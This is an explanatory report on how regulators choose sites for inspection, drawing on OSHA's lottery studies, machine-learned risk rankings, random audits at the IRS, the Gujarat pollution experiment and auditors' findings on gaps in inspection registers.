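Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, gives a more cautious account based on the analysis the researchers planned in advance. In that analysis, an inspection prevented 4% of serious injuries over four years, or 0.8 injuries, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The foundation calls this "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". The 4% is probably too low because it doesn't account for sites that were passed over at first but inspected later. Inspections seem to prevent injuries, but the evidence on how many is much weaker.

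Inspections would be worth their cost to OSHA even at the lower number, 0.8 injuries averted per inspection. The researchers value a serious injury at about $53,500 in medical care, lost wages and other costs, and an inspection cost the agency about $3,400. They put the benefit of each inspection at about $125,000, or 35 times its cost. At the lower number, the benefit would be about $43,000, more than 12 times the cost. Neither ratio includes what employers spend on correcting hazards.

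### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Comparison | Injuries counted | Estimated effect of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Firms picked at random and matched firms | Compensation claims | 9.4% fewer |
| Li and Singleton | Sites just above and just below the cut-off | DART cases | About 20% fewer |
| Johnson and colleagues | Sites picked and passed over in OSHA's lottery | Cases with days away from work, over five years | 9% fewer |
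| Arnold Ventures | The same lottery, analysed as planned | Cases with days away from work, over four years | 4% fewer |

Johnson and colleagues also applied the cut-off method to their own data and got about 22%, close to Li and Singleton's figure. They offer two reasons why this is so much higher than the lottery estimate of 9%. The cut-off method measures the effect only at sites near the cut-off, and they applied it to injuries in the following year, while the lottery estimate covers five years. An inspection that prevents a fifth of injuries at first, but whose effect then fades, could produce both numbers.

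Chance alone may explain the gap. The standard errors in the study's appendix imply that the 22% could be off by about 25 points in either direction, so it is consistent with 9%.

Li and Singleton found no change in injuries at the lower cut-off for the secondary list, whereas Johnson and colleagues found 8% fewer serious injuries just above it. The results differ because most offices never reached their secondary lists. In Li and Singleton's data, the lower cut-off therefore raised the inspection rate by less than 4 percentage points, too little to reveal an effect. Johnson and colleagues looked only at offices that had started the secondary list, where the cut-off raised the rate by 30 points. Their result is still uncertain (p = 0.09).

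All the studies of OSHA's programme rely on injuries that employers report, and an inspection may change what they report. An employer cited for a poor log may start recording more injuries, which hides part of the benefit. Another may record fewer to avoid a second visit, which creates a false benefit. When Johnson and colleagues left out every site that OSHA had cited for bad records, the effect of being picked rose slightly, from 3.5% to 4.0%. This gives some reassurance about employers that start recording more, but the test cannot detect a firm that hides injuries and never gets caught.

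### Sites the inspector did not visit

Inspecting one workplace can also prevent injuries at the firm's other workplaces. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, used the same lottery to study about 35,000 sites of firms with several workplaces. When OSHA inspected one site, the rate of serious injuries at the firm's other sites fell by 2.2% over the next four years. At other sites in the same region, it fell by 7.7%. Both results are statistically significant. The estimated drop at other sites under the same local OSHA office was larger, at 12.5%, but too imprecise to rely on.

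A firm that OSHA cites at one site has a reason to correct the same fault at its other sites, because finding it there can count as a repeat violation. Head office may also change a procedure at every site at once.

These small percentages can add up. Suppose a visit prevents 9% of the 20 serious injuries expected at one factory, or 1.8 injuries. If the firm has ten other factories with ten expected injuries each, preventing 2.2% of those prevents another 2.2 injuries. More than half of the benefit then comes from factories the inspector didn't visit, and a regulator that scores each site separately would miss that part. But the 2.2% is an average, and a chain of 500 shops may respond to one visit differently from a firm with three factories.

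The researchers found no clear effect on neighbouring firms, even in the same industry and postal area. Other research suggests that news of enforcement can reach other firms under some conditions. In a study that Johnson and colleagues summarise, Weil found that wage inspections at fast-food restaurants improved compliance at others nearby. In another study, OSHA press releases about penalties improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry. An unpublicised inspection of one warehouse may have no effect on the warehouse next door because the managers there never hear about it.

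### Choosing different sites for the same number of visits

OSHA's programme ranked sites by one year's injury rate, which was two years old when the visits began. The 2023 study also asks how many injuries OSHA would have averted if it had made the same number of visits to other sites on its lists. Nobody can rerun the decade, but the lottery allowed the researchers to estimate the answer in five steps:

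1. They split the lottery sites at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, they trained two models. One predicts how many serious injuries a site will have without a visit, and it learned from sites that the software had passed over. The other, called a causal forest, compares picked and passed-over sites with similar characteristics to estimate how many injuries a visit prevents at each kind of site.
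3. They scored the sites in the second half and marked the ones that each ranking would have sent inspectors to.
4. Among the marked sites, they compared the injuries at those the software had picked with the injuries at those it had passed over.
5. They multiplied the difference by the number of sites that the ranking would have selected, repeated the whole procedure with 250 random splits and took the middle result.

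The fourth step keeps a bad model from distorting the estimate. The models are used only to select the sites, and the lottery is then used to estimate how many injuries were averted there. If a model's selections had been poor, the comparison would have shown little or no gain.

The models used facts such as past injuries, industry, hours worked, earlier inspections and a credit score. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a blog post, quotes the results:

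| Ranking | Injuries averted, compared with OSHA's programme |
|---|---|
| OSHA's programme | 1.0 |
| Worst injury record over the previous four years | 1.9 times as many |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 times as many |
| Largest estimated effect of a visit | 2.2 times as many |

The best ranking would have kept up to 16,000 more workers from being injured over the decade, according to The Regulatory Review. The published study values the gain at up to $850 million, down from over $1 billion in an earlier version (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2019).

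Three-quarters of the gain comes from using four years of injury data instead of one, which can be done in a spreadsheet without machine learning. A site that has one bad episode every 20 years can top a one-year list, even though its managers may have fixed the problem long before an inspector arrives. Four bad years in a row are much less likely to be due to chance. The main list in OSHA's current programme still uses a single year's rate.

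Workplace size probably also explains some of the gain, since OSHA's injury rates don't account for it. The two models rank workplaces by number of injuries, which favours large ones, where the same percentage reduction prevents more injuries.

### Why expected harm is a good substitute

In OSHA's data, ranking sites by expected harm captured almost all of the available gain, although the example of sites A and B suggests it could be a serious mistake. One reason is that expected harm probably varies more between sites than the response to a visit does. If one site has 40 expected injuries and another has four, and visits prevent between 6% and 20% of them, a visit prevents at least 2.4 injuries at the first site and at most 0.8 at the second. The example of A and B works only because the two sites have similar numbers of expected injuries.

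The other reason is that a site's response to inspection is very hard to estimate. A regulator can check predicted injuries against what happens at sites it does not visit, and the researchers' model explained about two-thirds of the variation in those injuries. The regulator can never check how much harm an inspection averted at a single site, because it cannot both visit the site and leave it alone.

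Averaging over groups of sites helps only to a limited extent. Suppose the regulator has visited 20 sites like B and left 20 similar ones alone. If inspections reduce injuries by 20%, the expected totals are 120 injuries at the unvisited sites and 96 at the visited ones, a difference of 24. Chance alone typically moves that difference by about 15 injuries in either direction. A regulator that observes a difference of 24 therefore cannot rule out a true reduction of only 5%, for which the expected difference is 6.

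Averted harm is therefore the right basis for a ranking, but estimates of it are poor, whereas estimates of expected harm, a related quantity, are good. Johnson and colleagues tested both rankings on the lists from 2007 to 2010. Being picked averted 0.8 to 1.0 serious injuries a year at the sites with the most predicted injuries, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 at the sites with the largest estimated response, but the margins of error are too wide to show which ranking is better. The results were similar whether or not the models used data from later years, so OSHA could have achieved such gains with the information it had at the time.

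Ranking sites by expected injuries fails if a large group of dangerous sites barely responds to visits. Li and Singleton found clear signs of an effect in manufacturing and none in health services, although their estimates for separate industries are imprecise. If inspections really prevented no injuries in nursing homes, an agency using this ranking would keep sending inspectors there.

Ranking sites by averted harm alone can also be unfair. An inspection at site A might prevent little harm because the owner ignores inspectors. Sending inspectors to site B instead would leave the workers at A unprotected and reward the owner's stubbornness. In that case, A's low averted harm is a reason for stronger enforcement than an ordinary visit.

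### How far the results carry over

OSHA's lists contained about 92,000 entries over the decade, and the lottery sample has 16,141 of them. To estimate the gain for the complete lists, the researchers had to assume that inspections work the same way at the other sites. They tested part of this assumption and found that the model trained on lottery sites predicted injuries about equally well at the rest. They could not test the effect of an inspection this way, because nobody can observe that effect where there was no lottery.

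The findings are weaker evidence about workplaces that never appeared on the lists. For most of the decade, the survey behind the lists covered sites with at least 40 employees in hazardous industries and excluded construction. A small workshop might gain more from a visit because its owner has never heard of the rule, or less because it has few injuries to prevent.

Firms might also react to a new ranking. If they knew that four bad years would lead to an inspection, they might improve safety or hide injuries. Johnson and colleagues looked for such reactions at the old cut-offs. Sites just above the line were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than sites just below it, but the uninspected sites above the line had no fewer injuries afterwards. Injury reports also did not bunch just below the line, as they would have if firms had been lowering their reported numbers to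 avoid inspection.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because firms had little way of knowing whether they were on the inspection list. OSHA did not tell a site that it was on the list until an inspector arrived, and the cut-offs usually changed from year to year. The result may not hold under a stable rule that OSHA publishes.

### What to measure

Agencies usually report outputs, such as visits, citations and closed orders. These figures measure how busy the inspectors were, and an agency judged by them will look for violations that are easy to prove. Conversable Economist gives an example from taxes. Suppose the US tax authority audits ten people who each earned over $10 million. Nine audits find nothing and the tenth recovers $500,000. This is a poor result if auditors are judged by the share of audits that find a fault. They can raise that share by checking low-income families whose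 errors show up on a computer.

Outcomes, such as injuries, are closer to what the public wants, but they also mislead without a comparison. In Li and Singleton's data, the average DART rate fell from 7.3 to 5.7 in four years across all sites, inspected or not. An agency could truthfully announce that injuries had fallen by 22% at the sites it inspected, even if its visits had prevented no injuries.

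To estimate averted harm, an agency has to compare visited sites with similar ones that it left alone, and the surest way is to choose between them by lot. It also has to keep the right records. The problems that researchers met in California and at OSHA suggest what these are:

- the full list of sites in each draw, including those not selected, which the California researchers never had
- the date of every visit, because many sites that lose one draw receive a visit later
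- a permanent number for each site, since OSHA's inspection records had none and the researchers had to match names and addresses
- injuries at both groups for several years, if possible from a source that employers do not control

The last item is the easiest to lose. OSHA ended its injury survey in 2011, so the sites on the latest lists have fewer years of results. 15% of the lottery sample has no injury data after the draw. Where the records exist, the comparison is cheap. AISP estimates that the lottery study cost about $153,000, roughly what OSHA spent on 45 inspections.

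## Dividing inspections between risk tiers and random checks

Once a regulator has ranked its sites by risk, it has to decide how often to visit each group and whether to choose some sites at random. Sending every inspector to the highest-ranked sites averts the most harm this year if the scores are right. But if the scores are wrong, the regulator won't find out, because it has no inspections of lower-ranked sites to compare.

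### From scores to visit rates

The regulator with 1,000 workplaces can make 100 planned visits a year, and its high tier contains 100 sites. If a visit prevents 10% of a site's serious injuries, as assumed earlier, it prevents 0.2 injuries at a high-tier site, 0.05 at a medium-tier site and 0.01 at a low-tier site. Visiting every high-tier site once prevents 20 injuries a year, the most that 100 visits to different sites can achieve.

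Spreading the visits in proportion to expected harm looks fairer but prevents far fewer injuries than concentrating them. The high tier has 49% of the expected injuries, so it would get 49 visits, and the medium and low tiers would get about 37 and 14. Together these visits would prevent fewer than 12 injuries.

A badly placed boundary between tiers causes a similar loss. If the regulator adds 100 medium-risk sites to a top tier of 100 dangerous ones and then picks 100 of the 200 at random, about half of the visits go to medium-risk sites, and the total number of injuries averted falls to 12.5. The top tier should therefore be about as large as the number of visits the regulator can make there.

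With a bigger budget, the regulator could visit the high tier twice a year or start on the medium tier. A second visit to a high-risk site probably prevents less harm than the first, because the manager has already fixed the obvious faults. But a first visit to a medium-risk site prevents only a quarter as much harm as a first visit to a high-risk site, so the second high-risk visit is still the better choice if it prevents more than that. The general rule is to add visits to a tier until the next one would prevent more harm in another tier.

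### Sites near a boundary

Suppose the high tier starts at 1.25 expected injuries a year. A shop with a score of 1.3 gets a visit every year and a shop with 1.2 gets none, although no score is accurate enough to tell the two apart. A shop near the cutoff can also change tiers from year to year by chance.

The regulator can make the boundary between tiers less abrupt by raising the chance of a visit gradually with the score. It can also require a clear change in score before it moves a site between tiers, for example by admitting sites to the high tier at 1.4 and releasing them only below 1.1. Under this second rule, some sites that have improved keep getting visits they no longer need.

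OSHA exempts a recently inspected site from selection for 36 months, after which its software makes the site available again. The agency can also postpone a planned visit for up to 90 days if an employer has booked a full visit from OSHA's consultation service. These rules make inspections slightly more efficient, because inspectors do not repeat a recent check. But they also let the employer know when a planned visit is unlikely, and during that time only a complaint, an accident or another inspection programme would bring an inspector.

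### What 20 random visits cost and find

Now suppose the regulator makes 80 visits in the high tier and assigns the other 20 at random among the 900 remaining sites. The 80 visits prevent 16 injuries. The 900 sites have 210 expected injuries, or 0.23 each, so the 20 random visits prevent about 0.5. The total is about 16.5 injuries prevented a year, about 3.5 fewer than if all 100 visits went to the high tier.

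In return, the regulator may discover dangerous sites that it scored too low. If 5% of the 900 sites really belong in the high tier, the chance that 20 random visits include none of them is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The regulator therefore has a 64% chance of finding at least one, assuming that an inspector can recognise such a site in a single visit.

Finding none is weak reassurance. Let *s* be the true share of wrongly scored sites. The 95% upper limit is the value of *s* at which 20 visits would miss them all only 5% of the time:

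(1 − *s*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *s* ≈ 14%

After 20 visits without a find, there could still be about 125 dangerous sites outside the high tier. More random visits narrow the range, at a steady price of about 0.18 injuries each:

| Random visits | Injuries averted by all 100 visits | Cost of the random share | Chance of finding a wrongly scored site, if 5% are | Upper limit if none is found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
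| 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 0% | No limit |
| 10 | 18.2 | 1.8 | 40% | 26% |
| 20 | 16.5 | 3.5 | 64% | 14% |
| 40 | 12.9 | 7.1 | 87% | 7% |

A regulator can learn more for the same yearly cost by pooling results across years. Making 20 visits a year for three years gives a 95% chance of finding a wrongly scored site and lowers the upper limit to about 5%, as long as the sites do not change much over that time.

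The estimate of 3.5 additional injuries is also somewhat high, because it assumes that the regulator gives up visits to average high-tier sites. The regulator could instead give up visits to the 20 sites with the lowest scores in the tier. If those sites average 1.2 expected injuries instead of 2.0, the random share leads to only about 1.9 additional injuries.

Finding one dangerous site does not make up for even that loss, because the regulator already has more high-tier sites than it can visit, and moving a visit between equally dangerous sites prevents no extra injuries. The regulator gains if the discovery exposes a fault in the score. Suppose it leads the regulator to a trade in which each site has four expected injuries a year, twice the high-tier average. Each visit moved there prevents another 0.2 injuries, so moving 18 visits offsets the yearly loss from the random share.

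### Correcting the score

Random checks correct the risk score, deter firms that would otherwise expect never to see an inspector, and make the selection of firms hard to game or bias.

A risk score needs to be corrected with inspections of sites it did not select. The statistical model for the furniture factory starts from −2 and adds 0.8 for an old violation. If inspectors visit only sites with an old violation, because those score highest, every new record includes both numbers, and inspectors can estimate only their sum, −1.2, from the data. A model that starts from −1.2 and gives old violations no weight fits those records equally well. But for a site with a DART rate of 6 and no old violation, the original model gives a 31% chance of a serious violation and the other gives 50%. Inspectors cannot find out which is right by visiting more sites with old violations.

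Insurers have this problem when they investigate only the claims most likely to be fraudulent. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) compare that practice with drawing claims at random in proportion to their predicted chance of fraud, in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*. In their simulations, investigating only the top claims could leave the fraud-prediction model with the wrong weights no matter how long the simulation ran, while the proportional draw appeared to produce the right ones. They conjecture, but do not prove, the conditions under which a selection rule leads to the right weights.

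An insurer can provably fit its model in the usual way, as if it had chosen the claims to investigate at random, provided that the choice depends only on past results. The proof assumes that the chance of fraud depends only on the recorded facts of a claim. If an investigator picks a claim because the claimant sounded nervous, and nobody records that, the usual method can give wrong results.

The regulator with 1,000 workplaces would avert fewer than 12 injuries if it used a fully proportional draw. It would avert more by keeping most visits for the high tier and choosing the rest at random, and it would still get records from every kind of site.

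### Estimating the total while targeting

A regulator also needs to know how common violations are across the whole register, and targeted visits alone give a misleading answer. Suppose inspectors find serious violations at 48 of the 80 high-tier sites they visit and at 4 of the 20 random ones. That is 52% of the visits. But each high-tier visit represents 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25 sites, and each random visit represents 900 ÷ 20 = 45 sites. The estimate for the register is:

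48 × 1.25 + 4 × 45 = 240 sites, or 24%

Statisticians call this Horvitz-Thompson estimation. It weights each result by one divided by the site's chance of selection, so every site must have a known chance above zero. The regulator must therefore either choose its 80 high-tier sites at random too or include the 20 it leaves out in the other draw. The estimate is also imprecise with only 20 random visits, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 110 to 450 sites.

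The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) separates its random audits from its targeted ones. It selects about 15,000 tax returns a year at random for research audits, which check nearly every line. It uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, and to train the model that scores returns for ordinary audits. Ordinary audits target returns likely to understate the tax owed, and the IRS does not use their results for either purpose. Critics object that the random audits burden honest taxpayers and neglect areas where the IRS already knows people underpay.

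In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, working with IRS researchers, asked whether a single set of audits could do both jobs. They treated random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population of taxpayers, then tested several ways of choosing among them. Each method trained a model on the returns it had already chosen and used that model to choose the next ones.

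Auditing only the returns with the highest predicted adjustments brought in a lot of money, but the resulting estimates of total underpayment were badly biased. Adding even a few random audits greatly reduced the bias but did not guarantee an unbiased estimate, because the estimate still came from the model's predictions for unaudited returns.

Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, gives that guarantee and collects comparable revenue. It works as follows:

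1. The model predicts how much extra tax each return would yield.
2. The agency can set aside some audits for the very highest predictions.
3. A formula with an adjustable setting turns the predictions into weights. A low setting makes the weights nearly equal, and a high one favours the riskiest returns.
4. The method sorts the returns into groups with similar weights, picks a group at random with a higher chance for riskier groups, and then picks a return at random within it.
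5. After the audits, it weights each result by the return's chance of selection, as in the example of the 240 sites.

The drawback is a less precise estimate, and the adjustable setting lets the agency choose how much precision to give up for revenue. Precision can also be a legal requirement. US government guidelines from 2018 called for estimates of improper payments within 3 percentage points, though later guidelines gave agencies more freedom.

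The methods that collected the most money also audited more high earners and fewer people whose returns were correct, so better targeting can reduce the burden on honest taxpayers. Henderson and colleagues report that the IRS is using this and related research to improve how it selects audits. But they tested the methods on past audits, so their results cannot show how taxpayers would behave if they knew about the new rule.

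### A game between a regulator and a firm

Firms react to how a regulator selects them for inspection, and a simple inspection game shows why random selection helps. The firm chooses whether to spend $5,000 a year to comply, or to violate and pay a $50,000 penalty if inspected. The regulator chooses whether to make an inspection that costs $4,000, and it values catching a violation at $20,000.

| | Firm complies | Firm violates |
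|---|---|---|
| Regulator inspects | Firm loses $5,000, regulator loses $4,000 | Firm loses $50,000, regulator gains $16,000 |
| Regulator stays away | Firm loses $5,000, regulator loses nothing | Neither loses money, but workers are in danger |

If the regulator always inspects, the firm complies and the visits are wasted. If the regulator then stops inspecting, the firm violates, and inspecting becomes worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable. The firm is indifferent between complying and violating when the chance of a visit is 5,000 ÷ 50,000, or 10%. The regulator is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the chance of a violation is 4,000 ÷ 20,000, or 20%.

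If the penalty doubles to $100,000, firms still violate 20% of the time, because the regulator cuts its inspection rate to 5%. The higher penalty doesn't reduce violations because the regulator decides separately whether each visit is worthwhile.

The regulator does better if it commits in advance to visiting, say, 11% of such firms at random. A firm then expects to lose $5,500 by violating and $5,000 by complying, so it complies. This commitment is hard to keep, because the inspectors will find almost no violations and someone will propose cancelling the visits as a waste.

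In the example with 1,000 workplaces, a site outside the high tier can receive a planned visit only if some visits are assigned at random. With 20 random visits among 900 sites, its chance of one is 2.2%. At a penalty of $50,000, that deters only firms that can comply for less than about $1,100 a year. To deter firms with compliance costs of $5,000, the regulator would need at least 90 random visits or a penalty above $225,000. A small random share is a weak deterrent by itself, although complaints and accidents add to the chance of a visit.

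Shimshack and Ward (2019) make a stronger case for watching firms that rarely offend. Applying their analysis to the Clean Water Act, the US law on water pollution, they find that one more sanction deters ten times as many violations when regulators direct it at infrequent violators. This is because these firms seldom force the regulator to carry out its threat, so the threat costs little to maintain, and not because they respond more to punishment.

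That saving applies more to sanctions than to inspections. A regulator imposes a fine only when it finds a violation, but a random inspection costs the same whether the firm is careful or careless. The result therefore supports fining low-risk firms caught in violations more strongly than it supports inspecting them.

### Protecting the selection itself

A lottery also limits what a firm can gain by manipulating its score. A firm that gets out of the high tier by hiding injuries can still be drawn at random, as can an honest firm whose score is misleadingly low.

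Regulators' staff can also bias a selection, by avoiding a friend's factory or returning to one that pays bribes. OSHA therefore has software make the random draw for its local offices and forbids them to assemble batches by hand. An office can visit the sites in a batch in any order, but for three years after the cases are final it must keep its lists and its reasons for removing sites, so that an employer or an auditor can check whether it skipped a site.

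These rules protect the random draw only if the office inspects every site drawn. If an inspector can quietly drop two awkward sites from a batch of 20, the inspector is again choosing which sites to check.

### Extra inspections by lot in Gujarat

The best test of random visits against inspectors' own choices comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator, which inspects factories, orders them to install equipment and can shut them down.

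The experiment covered 960 plants, almost half of them in textiles. The researchers assigned 480 at random to receive extra inspections and left the rest under the usual regime. In 2008, the regulator visited each plant about 1.2 times on average, and about 40% of the plants received fewer visits than the rules prescribed. From August 2009, the experiment roughly doubled the inspection rate in the treatment group. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random, so inspectors could not direct them to the plants they suspected most. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a report came from.

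Pollution fell only slightly. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) reports that 61% of the comparison group's readings were within the legal limit when survey teams measured pollution at the end of the experiment. Extra inspections raised that share by about 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2, so even this small gain is uncertain. These figures exclude plants that were also testing new auditing rules in a parallel experiment. Some plants just over the limit had moved just under it, but the heavy polluters had not changed. The extra inspections had no detectable effect on the share of readings below two, five or ten times the limit.

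Most of the plants had installed the equipment the regulator required, and it cut pollution sharply when they ran it, according to *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary by the researchers in Microeconomic Insights. However, the regulator punished only extreme violators. Its penalties could be harsh, such as closing a plant or cutting off its water or electricity, but a plant picked at random would have escaped punishment even if it had been inspected every day.

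The experiment doubled *p* in the formula *p* × *F* > *c* for plants whose *F* was close to zero. On the extra visits, inspectors found many more plants above the limit, but no more plants at five or ten times the limit, because the regulator was already visiting those plants often.

### What the inspectors knew

To compare random visits with the regulator's own choices, Duflo and colleagues built a model in which the regulator receives a signal of each plant's pollution and chooses its visits to reduce pollution as much as possible. They used the experiment to estimate how plants respond. When the regulator chose its own visits, half of the plants received less than one a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. In the simulations, visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

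The factor of three comes from a model, but Duflo and colleagues also found direct evidence that inspectors knew something about which plants polluted most. At the end of the experiment, they measured pollution at plants in the comparison group. They did not give the readings to the regulator, but over the following year inspectors visited the dirtier plants more often. Plants at five or more times the limit received about 0.7 more visits than plants within it, compared with an average of 1.4 visits for all plants. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for each plant's size, industry, past penalties and the regulator's own recent readings. The inspectors must have been using information missing from these records, such as smells, rumours or complaints.

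The inspectors still had poor information. According to Microeconomic Insights, the regulator judged a plant's pollution for a whole year from a couple of spot checks of about 30 minutes each. Better measurement, such as continuous sensor readings, could therefore improve the inspectors' choices and the evidence against violators.

The quality of information also affects how steeply visit rates should rise with the score. In a separate simulation of 900 plants, Duflo and colleagues varied how much of the difference in pollution the regulator could observe, from 15% to 60%. A regulator with poor information did best by concentrating its visits on the plants that looked dirtiest, because only an extreme signal was good evidence that a plant was polluting enough to face a penalty. Better information also let it identify moderate polluters, some of which could clean up cheaply, so the best visit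 rates rose less steeply.

This advice holds for a regulator that wants to cut pollution now and takes the quality of its signal as given. The simulation leaves out the benefit of learning that the signal is wrong, which is the main reason for assigning a share of inspections at random.

### The case for discretion and the case against it

Inspectors can use facts that no database holds. They can act immediately on a foreman's warning or a new smell from a plant, which a risk score may not reflect for years. They can also respond when a firm learns to manipulate the scoring formula. In Gujarat, extra visits were much less effective because inspectors could not choose where to make them.

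However, the experiment compared inspectors' judgement with a lottery, not with a good score. A rule that sent the extra visits to plants with the worst past readings might have done as well as the inspectors, or better. In the American lottery data, ranking sites by four years of injuries would have roughly doubled the number of injuries OSHA's programme averted, but that analysis compared two rules and did not include inspectors' choices. Neither study settles whether an experienced inspector chooses sites better than a well-made score does.

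Discretion also makes corruption easier. The model of Gujarat's penalties allows for plants bribing visiting inspectors, and an inspector who chooses which plants to visit can choose the ones that pay. Even an honest inspector may keep returning to familiar firms. Outsiders cannot easily detect either problem, because they don't know how likely each site was to be chosen and have no list of the sites that could have been chosen instead. For the same reason, the regulator cannot use these visits to estimate how common violations are.

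A regulator can keep most of the benefit by letting inspectors choose the sites for a fixed number of visits. The regulator with 1,000 workplaces might use 70 visits for the highest scores, 20 for sites drawn by lottery and 10 for inspectors' choices. Inspectors would write down their reason for each choice before the visit. After several years, the regulator can compare what inspectors found in each group. If inspectors keep finding serious hazards at low-scoring sites they chose, the regulator can look through their written reasons for facts to add to the score.

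## Why high-risk sites go uninspected

A selection rule helps only if the regulator knows that a site exists, has an inspector free to go there and has the legal power to choose it. Public auditors in the United States and Canada have found many dangerous sites where one of these conditions was not met. The remedy depends on which one, since hiring more inspectors won't get a factory inspected if it is missing from the register.

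The most detailed evidence is in a 2012 audit by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, *OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting Program Has Limitations on Targeting and Inspecting High-Risk Worksites*. It covered August 2010 to September 2011 of OSHA's programme of inspections based on injury rates.

### Sites missing from the register

To find out how many dangerous sites the programme could never reach, the auditors took 2,291 worksites that federal or state inspectors had visited in 2008 and that had reported severe injuries. The programme's rules excluded 604 of them, or 26%, for at least one of these reasons:

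- 235 had 11 to 19 employees, and OSHA did not have permission to use injury data from such small sites for enforcement
- 229 were in 12 states and territories that OSHA's injury survey did not cover
- 181 were in 53 industries, such as amusement parks, that the survey left out despite their above-average injury rates

The real gap was wider because the auditors did not count sites as excluded solely because they had ten or fewer employees, and 637 sites were that small. The auditors also treated sites with 20 to 39 employees as covered, although OSHA did not add those until September 2011. For most of the audited period the minimum was 40 employees, which alone excluded half of the 2,291 sites.

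The 53 industries were missing because OSHA's industry list had barely changed since 2003, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics moved to a new system of industry codes. OSHA was still waiting for a rule change that would let it adopt the new codes. In the meantime, it surveyed 8,745 worksites in 124 low-hazard industries. The missing industries accounted for 200 of the 996 reports of deaths and catastrophes that OSHA received in 2010.

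OSHA agreed to revise the industry list and to encourage more states to take part, but it objected to adding sites with 11 to 19 employees. It said this would need a major policy change backed by evidence, and that national statistics show lower injury rates at small worksites than at mid-sized ones. The auditors replied that in OSHA's own survey, sites with 11 to 19 employees had higher rates than larger ones.

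OSHA's argument is stronger than the auditors'. The auditors compared only sites with injury rates high enough for the inspection lists, and a factory with 15 workers reaches that level with a single injury that keeps someone at home. The small sites that qualify will therefore have high rates even if small sites are safer on the whole. The auditors' count of severe injuries is better evidence. It shows that a substantial share of these injuries happen at small sites, but not that OSHA could find the dangerous ones without using many resources.

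The Auditor General of Ontario's *Health and Safety in the Workplace* (2019) estimates that the labour ministry's system contained only 28% of the province's businesses. No law required businesses to tell the ministry when they opened or closed. The ministry added a business only after a complaint or an incident, or when an inspector happened to notice it.

Many of the missing businesses were probably low-risk offices and shops, and Ontario had the lowest rate of lost-time injuries of any province from 2009 to 2017. But when the auditors checked a sample of workplace deaths, they found that the ministry had no earlier record of the business in 40% of cases, three-quarters of them in construction. Any regulator can calculate the share of deaths at unregistered sites by checking after each death whether the site was already on its register. A high share is a clear sign that the register is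 missing dangerous sites.

The obvious remedy is to compare the register with lists that other public bodies keep, such as business registrations, insurance claims and building permits, but putting these data to use can take years. The Auditor General of Ontario's follow-up report, *Health and Safety in the Workplace* (2021), found that the ministry had received a monthly extract of business registrations since April 2018 but was still not using it to update its register. Staff first had to match the names and addresses of businesses across several databases, which the ministry expected to finish in March 2023. Ten municipalities were sharing building permits informally, but a formal arrangement was harder because municipalities use different computer systems.

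Matching records cannot add a site that no agency has recorded. Ontario's builders had to notify the ministry only of projects worth $50,000 or more. Roofing jobs usually cost less, yet roofing accounted for 8% of workplace deaths from 2014 to 2018. The ministry planned to replace the threshold with one based on hazards, which would mean more paperwork for small builders, but it had not set a date for consulting them.

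A site can also be on the register without the data needed to score it. A September 2023 OIG audit, described in Occupational Health & Safety, found that an average of 59% of establishments failed to send OSHA their required yearly injury report from 2016 to 2020. OSHA could not tell whether a particular establishment had to report, so it could not remind the right employers or effectively cite those that ignored the rule. The low response is a warning sign, but OSHA cannot act on it without a list of who must report.

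Reports of individual accidents have similar gaps. In 2017, Ontario's ministry reviewed a sample of insurance claims for critical injuries and found that employers had failed to report 48% of the injuries to the ministry, although the law required it. An automatic notice from the insurer would close much of this gap, and the ministry was considering one in 2021.

### Listed sites that inspectors do not reach

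The best-known figure in the 2012 audit, that 84% of 13,827 targeted worksites received no inspection under the programme, overstates OSHA's failure. The total includes 5,172 sites in states that run their own safety programmes and were free to choose sites in other ways. California, for example, selects employers by their workers' compensation losses and made 557 inspections in high-hazard industries that year, none of which count in the auditors' figure. OSHA inspected 1,813, or 21%, of the 8,655 sites it was responsible for, and inspectors may have visited some of the others for a different reason, such as a complaint.

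The differences in inspection rates between OSHA's local offices are harder to excuse. Of the 83 offices with targeted sites, four inspected more than half of theirs and 20 inspected none. The office in Augusta, Maine, visited 96 of the 115 sites on its 2010 list, while Houston South visited one of 56. OSHA let its offices choose whether to begin a batch of sites and required them only to finish any batch they began.

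Some offices were also working through old lists. They visited 51 sites that OSHA had selected between 2002 and 2007. These sites had lower injury rates than those selected in 2010, and inspectors issued fewer citations at them, 4.4 per site compared with 5.7. The Toledo office didn't close a case from 2002 until 2010, and by then the company was out of business.

The auditors recommended that OSHA reconsider any site that had waited two years or more. OSHA replied that regional offices could already decide whether to pursue old cases, and the auditors answered that OSHA should check whether the offices were doing so. Dropping old sites saves visits, but it also lets offices discard awkward ones, so they should record a reason for each site they drop.

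A regulator can spot this problem by comparing the share of listed sites that each office visits. It can fix the problem by setting a minimum for each office or by lending inspectors between offices, though lending adds travel time. In a later audit, the Department of Labor OIG recommended that OSHA set measurable inspection goals for each of the programme's lists and monitor its progress. That recommendation is still listed as open on OIG's page for the audit, as are five of the other six.

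Sending a letter costs a regulator much less than an inspection. At the time of the 2012 audit, OSHA wrote to about 15,000 employers with high injury rates, urging them to seek advice. Regional officials told the auditors that more employers then asked for consultations. OSHA was also running a study in which some employers received no letter, some only a letter, and some both a letter and an inspection. A study like this can show how much of the benefit of an inspection a letter alone can achieve.

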